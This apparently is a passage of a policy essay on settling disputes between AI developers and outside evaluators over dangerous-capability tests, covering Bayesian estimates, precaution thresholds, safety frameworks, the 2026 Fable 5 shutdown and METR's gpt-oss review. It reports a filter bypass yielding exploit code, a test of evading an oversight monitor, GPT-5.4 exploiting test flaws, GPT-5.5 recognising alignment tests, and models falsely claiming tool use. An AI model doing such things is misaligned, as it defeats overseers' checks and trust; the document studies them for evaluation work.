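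The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The developer's failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.95 and the outsider's success by 0.8/0.1, which gives odds of 1.8, or a probability of 64%. The order of the tests makes no difference. The success has much more influence because it multiplies the odds by 8, while the failure only roughly halves them. If the outside test had failed as well, the estimate would have dropped to about 5%.

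### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that the rates are guesses. To measure a false positive rate, an evaluator could run the test on models known to lack the ability. But even if 20 such models all failed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 models, all failing. Sensitivity is just as hard to measure, because it requires models known to have the ability. Even less evidence supports the prior, and one sensible person could easily start from 10% and another from 50%.

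The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a wrong result on one doesn't make a wrong result on the other more likely. Tests that share questions or a harness break this assumption. Suppose a second outside evaluator repeats the first one's success, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. If the tests are independent, the estimate rises from 64% to 94%. But suppose both evaluators used the same practice network, with the same bug for Heron to exploit. If a capable model that passed the first test would pass the second 90% of the time, and an incapable model that passed the first would pass the second 70% of the time, the estimate rises only to 70%. Failures can mislead in the same way when both sides use the same weak harness.

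Selective reporting also distorts the estimate. Suppose the developer ran three independent tests like the one in the example and published only one that the model failed. That result should lower the estimate from 30% to 27%, instead of to 18%, because even a model with the capability would fail at least one of the three tests 88% of the time.

Heron may be able to break into some office networks and not others, or may succeed one time in five. A single probability that Heron can break into office networks hides these differences. The parties can reduce the problem by stating the claim precisely, for example that Heron succeeds in at least one attempt in ten against a specified network.

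### What the calculation is still good for

These objections are strong enough that nobody should quote 64% as a finding. The calculation is more useful for showing which missing fact matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Values tried | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 10% to 50% | 32% to 81% |
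| Developer's sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 74% to 27% |
| Developer's false positive rate | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 63% to 68% |
| Outsider's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 53% to 68% |
| Outsider's false positive rate | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 95% to 38% |

The conclusion depends mainly on whether the outsider's success was genuine and whether the developer's test would have detected the ability. The developer's false positive rate hardly matters, so arguing about it would waste time. Reading the transcripts of the outsider's successful attempts should come first, since it may take only a few hours. The developer could then run its harness on tasks that Heron is already known to solve and see how many it misses.

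The calculation also shows what the parties disagree about. If they use the same rates and still reach very different answers, they disagree about the prior, and arguing further about harnesses won't help. It is best to do the calculation before the results arrive, when neither side knows which assumptions will favor it. Developers could also say in advance which results would change their conclusions. Reed and colleagues examined reports from spring 2025 on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no concrete conditions of this kind in any of them.

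### How likely a danger must be before precaution pays

The developer's decision depends on both the 64% chance that Heron has the ability and how harmful it would be to wrongly assume that Heron has it or wrongly assume that it doesn't.

Let p be the probability that Heron has the ability. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from wrongly leaving them off, after subtracting what they would have cost. Adding safeguards is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Leaving them off has an expected cost of pL. The two are equal when

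p = C / (C + L)

and precaution pays whenever p is higher than that.

Suppose the safeguards would cost $40 million in computing and lost sales, and that if Heron has the ability, releasing it without them carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. That is on the scale of severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so L is $1.96 billion after subtracting the cost of the safeguards. The break-even probability is 40/2,000, or 2%.

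The developer should therefore have added safeguards at 18%, before the outside evaluator tested anything. If both tests had failed, the figure would have been 5%, and the developer should still have added them. Neither test could have changed the decision in this example, so the developer has no reason to wait until the dispute is settled.

The answer can change if the developer counts only its own losses. If lawsuits and lost business would cost it only $100 million of the expected $2 billion, its private L is $60 million and its break-even point is 40%. At a probability of 18%, it would be better off leaving the safeguards out, although everyone else would be worse off. A developer and an outside evaluator can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do, because most of the possible harm falls on other people.

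The break-even point depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which is usually much less certain than the model's ability. If that chance were 0.03% instead of 1%, L would be $20 million and the break-even point would be 67%, just above the 64% estimate, so reading the transcripts could decide the matter. The safeguards may also prevent only half the damage, which would double the original break-even point to 4%.

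Developers also have more than two options. They can monitor users more closely, block certain requests, restrict a model to vetted customers, delay it or withdraw it. Each option has different drawbacks and prevents a different share of the harm, so a probability of harm too low to justify withdrawing a model may easily justify closer monitoring. Reversible options are easier to justify, because the developer bears their drawbacks only until better evidence arrives. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not revoke access afterwards.

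### Acting because a capability cannot be ruled out

No developer's framework contains this formula, but some have rules with a similar effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter measures against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

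This kind of rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. It also settles many disputes between developers and outside evaluators without deciding which side is right, because a credible success by either side makes the ability hard to rule out. In the Heron example, an 18% chance would be too high under any reasonable reading of the rule. If the safeguards are expensive, the developer has a reason to test thoroughly, since a weak test wouldn't exempt it from adding them.

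Anthropic's precaution had fairly few drawbacks. The new filters were aimed only at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected them to block legitimate requests only occasionally. Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also gained experience running the protections before it was sure that a model needed them.

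The rule's weak point is deciding when a capability counts as ruled out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time let a model keep the lighter protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase that sets no numerical cutoff. A strict reading of the rule would require safeguards on nearly every model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent, while a loose one would let a developer dismiss an outsider's success as a fluke. Because the developer chooses the reading, the rule works best when outsiders can see the evidence behind that choice.

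OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It did this before announcing the "Critical" rating. Waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls when OpenAI knew least about it.

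### What current frameworks do with mixed evidence

Under OpenAI's framework, a model first takes automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, which may include tests by outsiders. The decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

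Holistic judgement has advantages over a fixed formula. The group can discount a high score if the answers had leaked, or a low one if the harness was poor. But the rules in OpenAI's framework for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold give outside results no particular weight. If an outsider's result conflicts with OpenAI's, OpenAI decides which one to believe.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels in advance, each with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A new version in February 2026 dropped that structure, mainly because Anthropic thought pausing on its own could leave the field to less careful rivals. Mixed evidence was also a problem. AiNews reported that Anthropic had found a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, which made them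 less useful than it had hoped as signals for the industry to act together.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. For its own models, it publishes regular risk reports that must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision in most cases. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review of a report, the reviewers must state where they disagree and why. That at least makes the disagreement public, but the policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances.

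Anthropic has largely avoided the problem of mixed evidence for one threshold, which is whether a model could help a novice make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against misuse for such weapons, so a new dispute over that capability need not change the safeguards.

Flexible rules make it hard for outsiders to predict what a developer will do when the evidence is mixed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, which a reader would need to know to work out a developer's break-even point. The scores measure what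 developers put in writing, which may not reflect what they do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the criticism of vague wording still applies to phrases like "strong argument" and "holistic judgment".

A reader of OpenAI's 2025 framework could not have predicted from it alone how the company would respond to Astra. The framework called for halting development of a "Critical" model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused much of its work with Astra but let some training continue under new security rules. That is arguably consistent with the framework, since those rules could count as the missing safeguards.

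Some frameworks also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, because L is smaller if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry, as each company uses another's lower standards to justify its own.

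### What precaution costs

The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is huge and irreversible and the safeguards are temporary and impose little burden. But some safeguards are burdensome, and the burden doesn't fall only on the developer.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. In August 2026 it also reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its upcoming models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to Astra and partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

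Safeguards hurt users when they block harmless work. Anthropic sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made this safety margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A programmer asking for help with an ordinary bug might be refused because the request resembled an attack.

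The harm to defenders can be more serious, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited "defender's window" in which to strengthen systems before attackers widely obtain the same abilities. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in this argument, but it also has evidence. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as serious. Keeping such a model from everyone would have left those flaws in place for longer.

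OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. This makes misuse harder while defenders still get most of the benefit, so C is much lower for a restricted release than for withholding the model. Defenders who can't easily pass the vetting, such as volunteers who maintain free software, are the most likely to lose out.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

A much more expensive precaution followed a disputed assessment in June 2026. The dispute was mainly about whether Anthropic's safeguards had failed in a way that mattered, rather than about the model's underlying ability. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners.

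Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon and at least five other companies then called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone.

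Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed its importance. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company called the flaws minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

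If that is right, Amazon's finding was weak evidence of danger. Fable 5 could have found those flaws whether or not the bypass gave access to its most dangerous abilities, so its success should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that the bypass did so. The bypass was still a warning about the filters, because a method that works on harmless tasks might, with more effort, work on harmful ones. Anthropic was also judging its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily test its claim by trying the same prompts on the other models.

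The government may have had other reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response to the problem. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that nearly all the public information was second-hand, and much of it came from people with a stake in the story. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell how likely the government thought harm was, or how it weighed the order's downsides.

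Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, and that allied governments that had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems lost it as well. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

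Judged on Amazon's finding alone, the order looks excessive, because a better filter dealt with the problem with far less disruption. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. That position is consistent with its accepting a "cannot rule out" standard for Opus 4 a year earlier. The precaution in 2025 was a narrow filter that Anthropic could later remove, and losing the whole product, as happened in 2026, requires much stronger evidence of danger.

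Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. One criterion is how much it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, which was the main point in dispute in June. A shared scale would let the parties argue about a specific score instead of whether a finding is "serious". But the companies drafting it also sell the models, so the scale will be more credible if government evaluators help set the levels that justify a withdrawal.

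## Settling a disagreement through shared testing and outside review

Developers and outside evaluators seldom publish results for the same test on the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database of public results covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a test, of which only 180 had results from both the developer and an outsider. For those 180, the outsiders' entries contained on average 17% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries contained none. The database may have missed details that a system card gives elsewhere, but anyone trying to settle a disagreement will usually need more information than either side has published.

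It makes sense to start with the cheapest steps, because they may make the expensive ones unnecessary:

| Step | What it takes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange settings and transcripts | Hours or days of reading | Different checkpoints, questions, budgets or scoring rules, as well as cheating and refusals |
| Rerun some of the tasks | A small share of the original computing | Chance, or a fault in one side's copy of the model |
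| Swap harnesses | Engineers' time as well as computing | Differences in elicitation |
| Agree in advance what would change each side's mind | Little money, but each side gives up room to argue | Disagreement about what a result means or where a threshold lies |
| Bring in a third party | Weeks of work and access to confidential material | Biased judgements and mistakes that both sides share |

### Exchanging settings and transcripts

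The developer and the outside evaluator can share only the records they have kept. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells them to keep full records of every run, including the model's inputs and outputs and how any AI marker graded the outputs. It also tells them to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings.

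Reading transcripts can greatly change a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's test runs of GPT-5.4 at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a developer had published the higher figure and METR the lower one, the transcripts would have explained the gap without new testing.

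Transcripts can also weaken a reassuring result. The safety lab Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. It may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

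Some transcripts are too sensitive to publish. Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of how to get past safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The developer and evaluator can exchange such material privately. Transcripts from a held-out test are harder to share because they reveal its questions. The evaluator could hand over a sample and stop using the questions in it.

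### Rerunning some of the tasks

The network's guidance also recommends checking early results against the developer's reported scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's science score, partly because the evaluator may have a degraded copy of the model. For example, the company hosting the model may have stored its parameters less precisely to save memory, or may be feeding it text in the wrong format.

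The guidance suggests running this check on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. A score on five questions has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, so the check would catch only a badly broken copy. Settling a disputed score takes many more attempts.

Suppose the two sides have matched their settings, but Heron still reads 12 of the 20 files for the developer and only 6 of those 12 for the evaluator. Rerunning only the six files on which the results differ, once each, would be misleading. If Heron had a 50% chance of reading a particular file for either party, their results would differ half the time by luck alone. Files chosen because the results differed will include some that differed by luck, so the gap will tend to shrink on a second try even if part of it is real.

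Each side should therefore make perhaps ten new attempts at each of the six disputed files, and at a few files on which they had agreed, and leave the original attempts out of the comparison. With 60 attempts per side on the disputed files, a gap of more than about 18 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

### Swapping harnesses

If the gap survives, each side can run the test with both harnesses, keeping the checkpoint and token budget the same. These invented results show how many of the 20 files Heron might read:

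| | With the developer's harness | With the evaluator's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | 12 | 7 |
| Evaluator runs the test | 11 | 6 |

Changing the harness changes the score by five files, whoever runs the test, and changing the tester changes it by only one, so the harness explains most of the gap. If the developer had instead got 12 and 11, and the evaluator 7 and 6, the harness would explain very little, and the parties should compare their computers and their copies of the model. If the developer's harness raised the score only when the developer ran it, the cause might be skill or an unrecorded setting. The two sides would need to repeat the tests to be sure of any of this, since a difference of one or two files could easily be chance.

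Developers may not want to share an internal harness because it could be commercially valuable. OpenAI has partly solved this for its own models by giving evaluators advice on elicitation and asking them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its public coding harness. It recommends using the strongest credible harness to find out what a model can do, and a shared harness or fixed set of harnesses to compare models.

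That advice is sound, but OpenAI also suggests its own product, Codex, as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested OpenAI's models with a harness designed for Claude.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal tests on the other's public models. The tests mostly covered how the models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users or help with crimes, although Anthropic also tested their ability to evade oversight. Both companies relaxed some external filters so that the other's tests could run. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, the same day as Anthropic.

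In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain that Anthropic avoided precise numerical comparisons between its models and OpenAI's because they had more access to Claude and more experience with it. Their tools didn't work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, and they couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

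Bowman and colleagues' harness was also a problem. In many of the tests, models had to call tools by writing special tags in ordinary text instead of through the mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. The researchers thought these mistakes hardly affected their results on flattery and misuse, but made the most complex tool-based tests hard to interpret.

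SHADE-Arena, the test of evading oversight, shows how a harness can distort a comparison. A model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the second. Claude models completed the harmful task much more often than OpenAI's. The test used OpenAI's normal tool mechanism but discarded the models' hidden reasoning after each turn, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Bowman and colleagues therefore compared each model's success on the harmful task with its success on the ordinary one. They attributed most of Claude's lead to Claude being generally more competent in that harness rather than especially good at sabotage.

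Evaluators could use the same check elsewhere. If a model also does unexpectedly badly on harmless tasks that need the same tools, the harness may be causing its low score on the dangerous tasks.

The two companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. As competitors, each had a reason to make the other look bad. Even so, Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models overall, or better. This finding is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly on misuse.

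Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. It thinks publishing test materials would let more people check its results. That is probably right for tests of behaviour, but publishing a hacking or biology test could help attackers or spoil the test for later models.

### Agreeing in advance what would change each side's mind

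More testing won't settle a disagreement if each side can explain away any result. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would change the next step. The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they receive the model. This makes it harder to change the question once the answer is known.

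Heron's developer and evaluator could agree to run the test again with a budget of ten million tokens. If Heron reads at least ten files without cheating, the developer will add safeguards. If it reads three or fewer, the evaluator will withdraw its claim that Heron can break into most of the practice computers. If it reads four to nine, they will make a set number of further attempts. They should also name someone to decide whether a success counts as cheating. The developer should disclose any earlier runs of the test, since otherwise it could propose a cutoff that it already knows Heron will miss.

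The parties have to agree on this before the runs it covers, so they may want to start before they rerun tasks or swap harnesses. It takes little time, and even a failure to agree can show what the dispute is about. If the developer can't name any score that would persuade it to add safeguards, the parties disagree about the threshold or the acceptable risk, not Heron's score.

### Choosing a third party

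A third party can run its own tests on the model or carry out a methodology review, which checks how the developer ran its tests without rerunning them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers largely control who tests their models, who pays, and how the results are interpreted. A third party chosen only by the developer is unlikely to satisfy the outside evaluator, so both sides should agree on who the third party is and what it may see.

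Both sides must also accept that the reviewer could find against them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm developers' claims, build confidence in them and add expertise. Those aims are reasonable for routine work, but in a dispute the reviewer must be equally free to conclude that the developer is wrong.

### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

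The best-documented methodology review concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI also made and tested its own malicious versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

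OpenAI wanted to know whether these versions reached "High", the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. It compared them with o3, which it had already judged below that level. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The hacking version scored three points lower than o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any simulated network attacks, even with hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below "High".

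OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It didn't ask them to repeat the experiments because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously trained version of another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

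METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, but only if the recommendations concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

Several of METR's recommendations were about ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so a model's rating could depend on ProtocolQA alone. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overstated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-120b on procedures containing deliberate mistakes and wrote a new test based on 52 procedures that aren't available online.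 The model still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below OpenAI's warning level on the new test.

According to METR, OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's own table add up to 8. METR classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on the criteria for "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI lists its clarification of those criteria among the changes it made, which may explain the difference.

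OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, six of them urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so there could be at most 11 urgent recommendations, not 12. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled some of them differently. A single published list with both sides' verdicts on each item would have avoided this confusion.

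OpenAI explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to have the model generate several candidate answers on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected it to add little on the others. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test measured the same skill.

In its sixth urgent request, METR asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI answered that it decides by "a holistic process". After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Such thresholds could constrain OpenAI's staff, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI changed them after seeing the results. METR suggested that a developer could update its thresholds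 regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a passage about the criteria for "High" that compared the published paper with an earlier, confidential draft. Readers therefore can't see what changed between the two versions on the subject METR was least satisfied with.

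### What a methodology review can and cannot establish

The review improved the experiments before OpenAI made its decision, which a critique published after the release could not have done. Reviewers with relevant expertise also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's tests and training methods, which gives readers some reason to think they were suited to the question.

METR's review doesn't show that OpenAI's scores were right, because METR did not rerun the tests. It also did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR had to accept OpenAI's assumptions about attackers' resources, so it did not consider, for example, a biology company that retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and then published the result.

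The review also could not guarantee that OpenAI had found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their harnesses were simple, and the model might have done better with knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an attacker on a live network would risk discovery long before then.

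In tests run with SecureBio, the maliciously trained versions scored about as well on average as o3, which gives some outside support to OpenAI's main comparison in biology. Since the weights are now public, any group with enough money and skill could also repeat the training. Outsiders can't check a review of a closed model's tests that way, so the reviewer should rerun at least a sample of the tests on the developer's computers.

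Evaluators may have another way to publish disputed findings. One of the contract extracts OpenAI has released allows noncommercial researchers to publish results from publicly released versions of its models without OpenAI's approval. An evaluator under those terms could wait for the release and repeat tests whose results it couldn't publish before, though the public version's safeguards might hide the disputed ability.

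A developer can also share confidential information without keeping a veto over the evaluator's conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. The report isn't fully transparent, because METR removed some supporting details without marking every omission.

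### What reporting standards ask for

Better reports would prevent some disputes and make others easier to settle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Reports should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the margin of error. They should also include a sample question and specify which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability.

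Some of the criteria deal directly with disagreement. A report should describe any notable dispute over what the results mean and state how long staff had to interpret them before the model's release. It should also specify what evidence would have changed the conclusion and whether the developer registered this in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. NTI's working group plans its own reporting template for biology evaluations.

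Reed and colleagues, who had helped write STREAM, used it to audit the 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria they counted. Reports met another eight only in part, and no report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions or full account of elicitation in any report. Anthropic's report, for example, gave results for 33 private questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

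The developers could have filled some of the gaps by copying each other's reporting practices. Google's report gave margins of error for a virology test but no human scores to compare with the model's, while the other two reports gave human scores but no margins of error. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so others were probably worse. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. Their audit covers only three reports from a few months of 2025.

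Their method would also work for disputes over marking. Two analysts rated most of the tests separately. All three authors then met to settle the differences, and voted in the few cases where they still disagreed. They sent their ratings to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test, because the checklist covers only how clearly developers report their work. Such a report would still give an outside evaluator most of what it needs to find out why its own result differed.

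### Who has to respond to an adverse finding

Developers may not respond publicly when outside evaluators publish a worrying result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

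The 14% figure includes only specific measures, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company documented publicly and credited to the finding. It excludes private fixes and public ones that didn't mention the evaluator. Developers have reasons to fix security problems quietly, so the true rate of response is probably higher, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

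The definition also seems to leave out justified disagreement. If an evaluator's finding were a false positive, the right response would be to explain the mistake publicly, with evidence, rather than add a safeguard. Under the study's definition, a company that gave such an explanation would appear to have made no proportionate response. Stephen Casper, a co-author, has argued for wider outside access to models, but the study's definitions are public, so readers can judge them for themselves.

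Even with these limits, the study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company accepted a finding, rejected it or never looked at it. Governments did little to make up for this. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had influenced policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The law does little to make the parties settle a disagreement. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice sets stricter standards for testing. According to the international network, it requires evidence that evaluations measure what they are meant to, that their results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. An evaluator could cite those requirements in a dispute, but the code is vague about access, which would make them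 harder to enforce.

A Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on the regulation of industries such as drugs and transport. A simple version would give the developer a fixed period to accept a finding and say what it will change, reject it and publish its evidence, or propose a test to settle the matter. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily for gpt-oss when it published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. The evaluator should then have to reply too, since it may have made the mistake.
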